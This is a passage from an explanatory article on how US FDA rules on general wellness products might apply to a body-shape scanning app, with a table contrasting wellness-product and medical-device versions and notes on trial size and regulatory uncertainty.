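people. For EAGLE's rise from 1.6% to 2.1%, that is about 11,400 in each group, close to the number EAGLE had. A trial that aimed to show fewer deaths would probably have to be larger or last much longer.

### Wellness product or medical device?

The prototype has no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the team can't market it in the United States as a test for disease. Whether a future app needs clearance depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

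FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that US law does not treat software as a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. According to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules for products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, if those products pose little risk to users.

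In January 2026 the FDA added conditions for wellness products that use noninvasive sensors to estimate bodily values such as blood pressure. The maker can't intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an FDA-authorized device. The product can't prompt specific medical action, and any values that look like clinical measurements need validation. An app may suggest seeing a professional only if it doesn't name a disease or a diagnostic threshold, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

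The guidance doesn't mention body-shape scans, but its conditions suggest how the FDA might treat different versions of an app:

| What the app shows | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A smaller waist than last month and encouragement to keep exercising | Wellness product |
| An estimated visceral fat area of 140 square centimetres | Possibly a wellness product, if the maker has validated the figure and gives no medical advice |
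| A high risk of heart failure and advice to get an echocardiogram | Medical device |

The version Pyrros describes belongs in the last row. The middle row is the hardest to judge, because a user who sees 140 square centimetres can look up the usual threshold of 100 and draw a medical conclusion that the app is not allowed to give. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, so developers can't always tell which rules apply.

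The rules can also change quickly. In mid-2025 the FDA insisted that products that estimate blood pressure were medical devices, but its new guidance allows some of them as wellness products, according to Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026). RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* describes two papers in *JAMA* suggesting that low-risk consumer health technology may need more oversight.

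A company could therefore sell a simple version of the scan as a wellness product before anyone had shown that it improves health. Clearance as a medical device would require more evidence of accuracy but wouldn't guarantee a health benefit. All three algorithms in the British stethoscope had regulatory approval, yet practices that received the stethoscope found no more heart failure than other practices.
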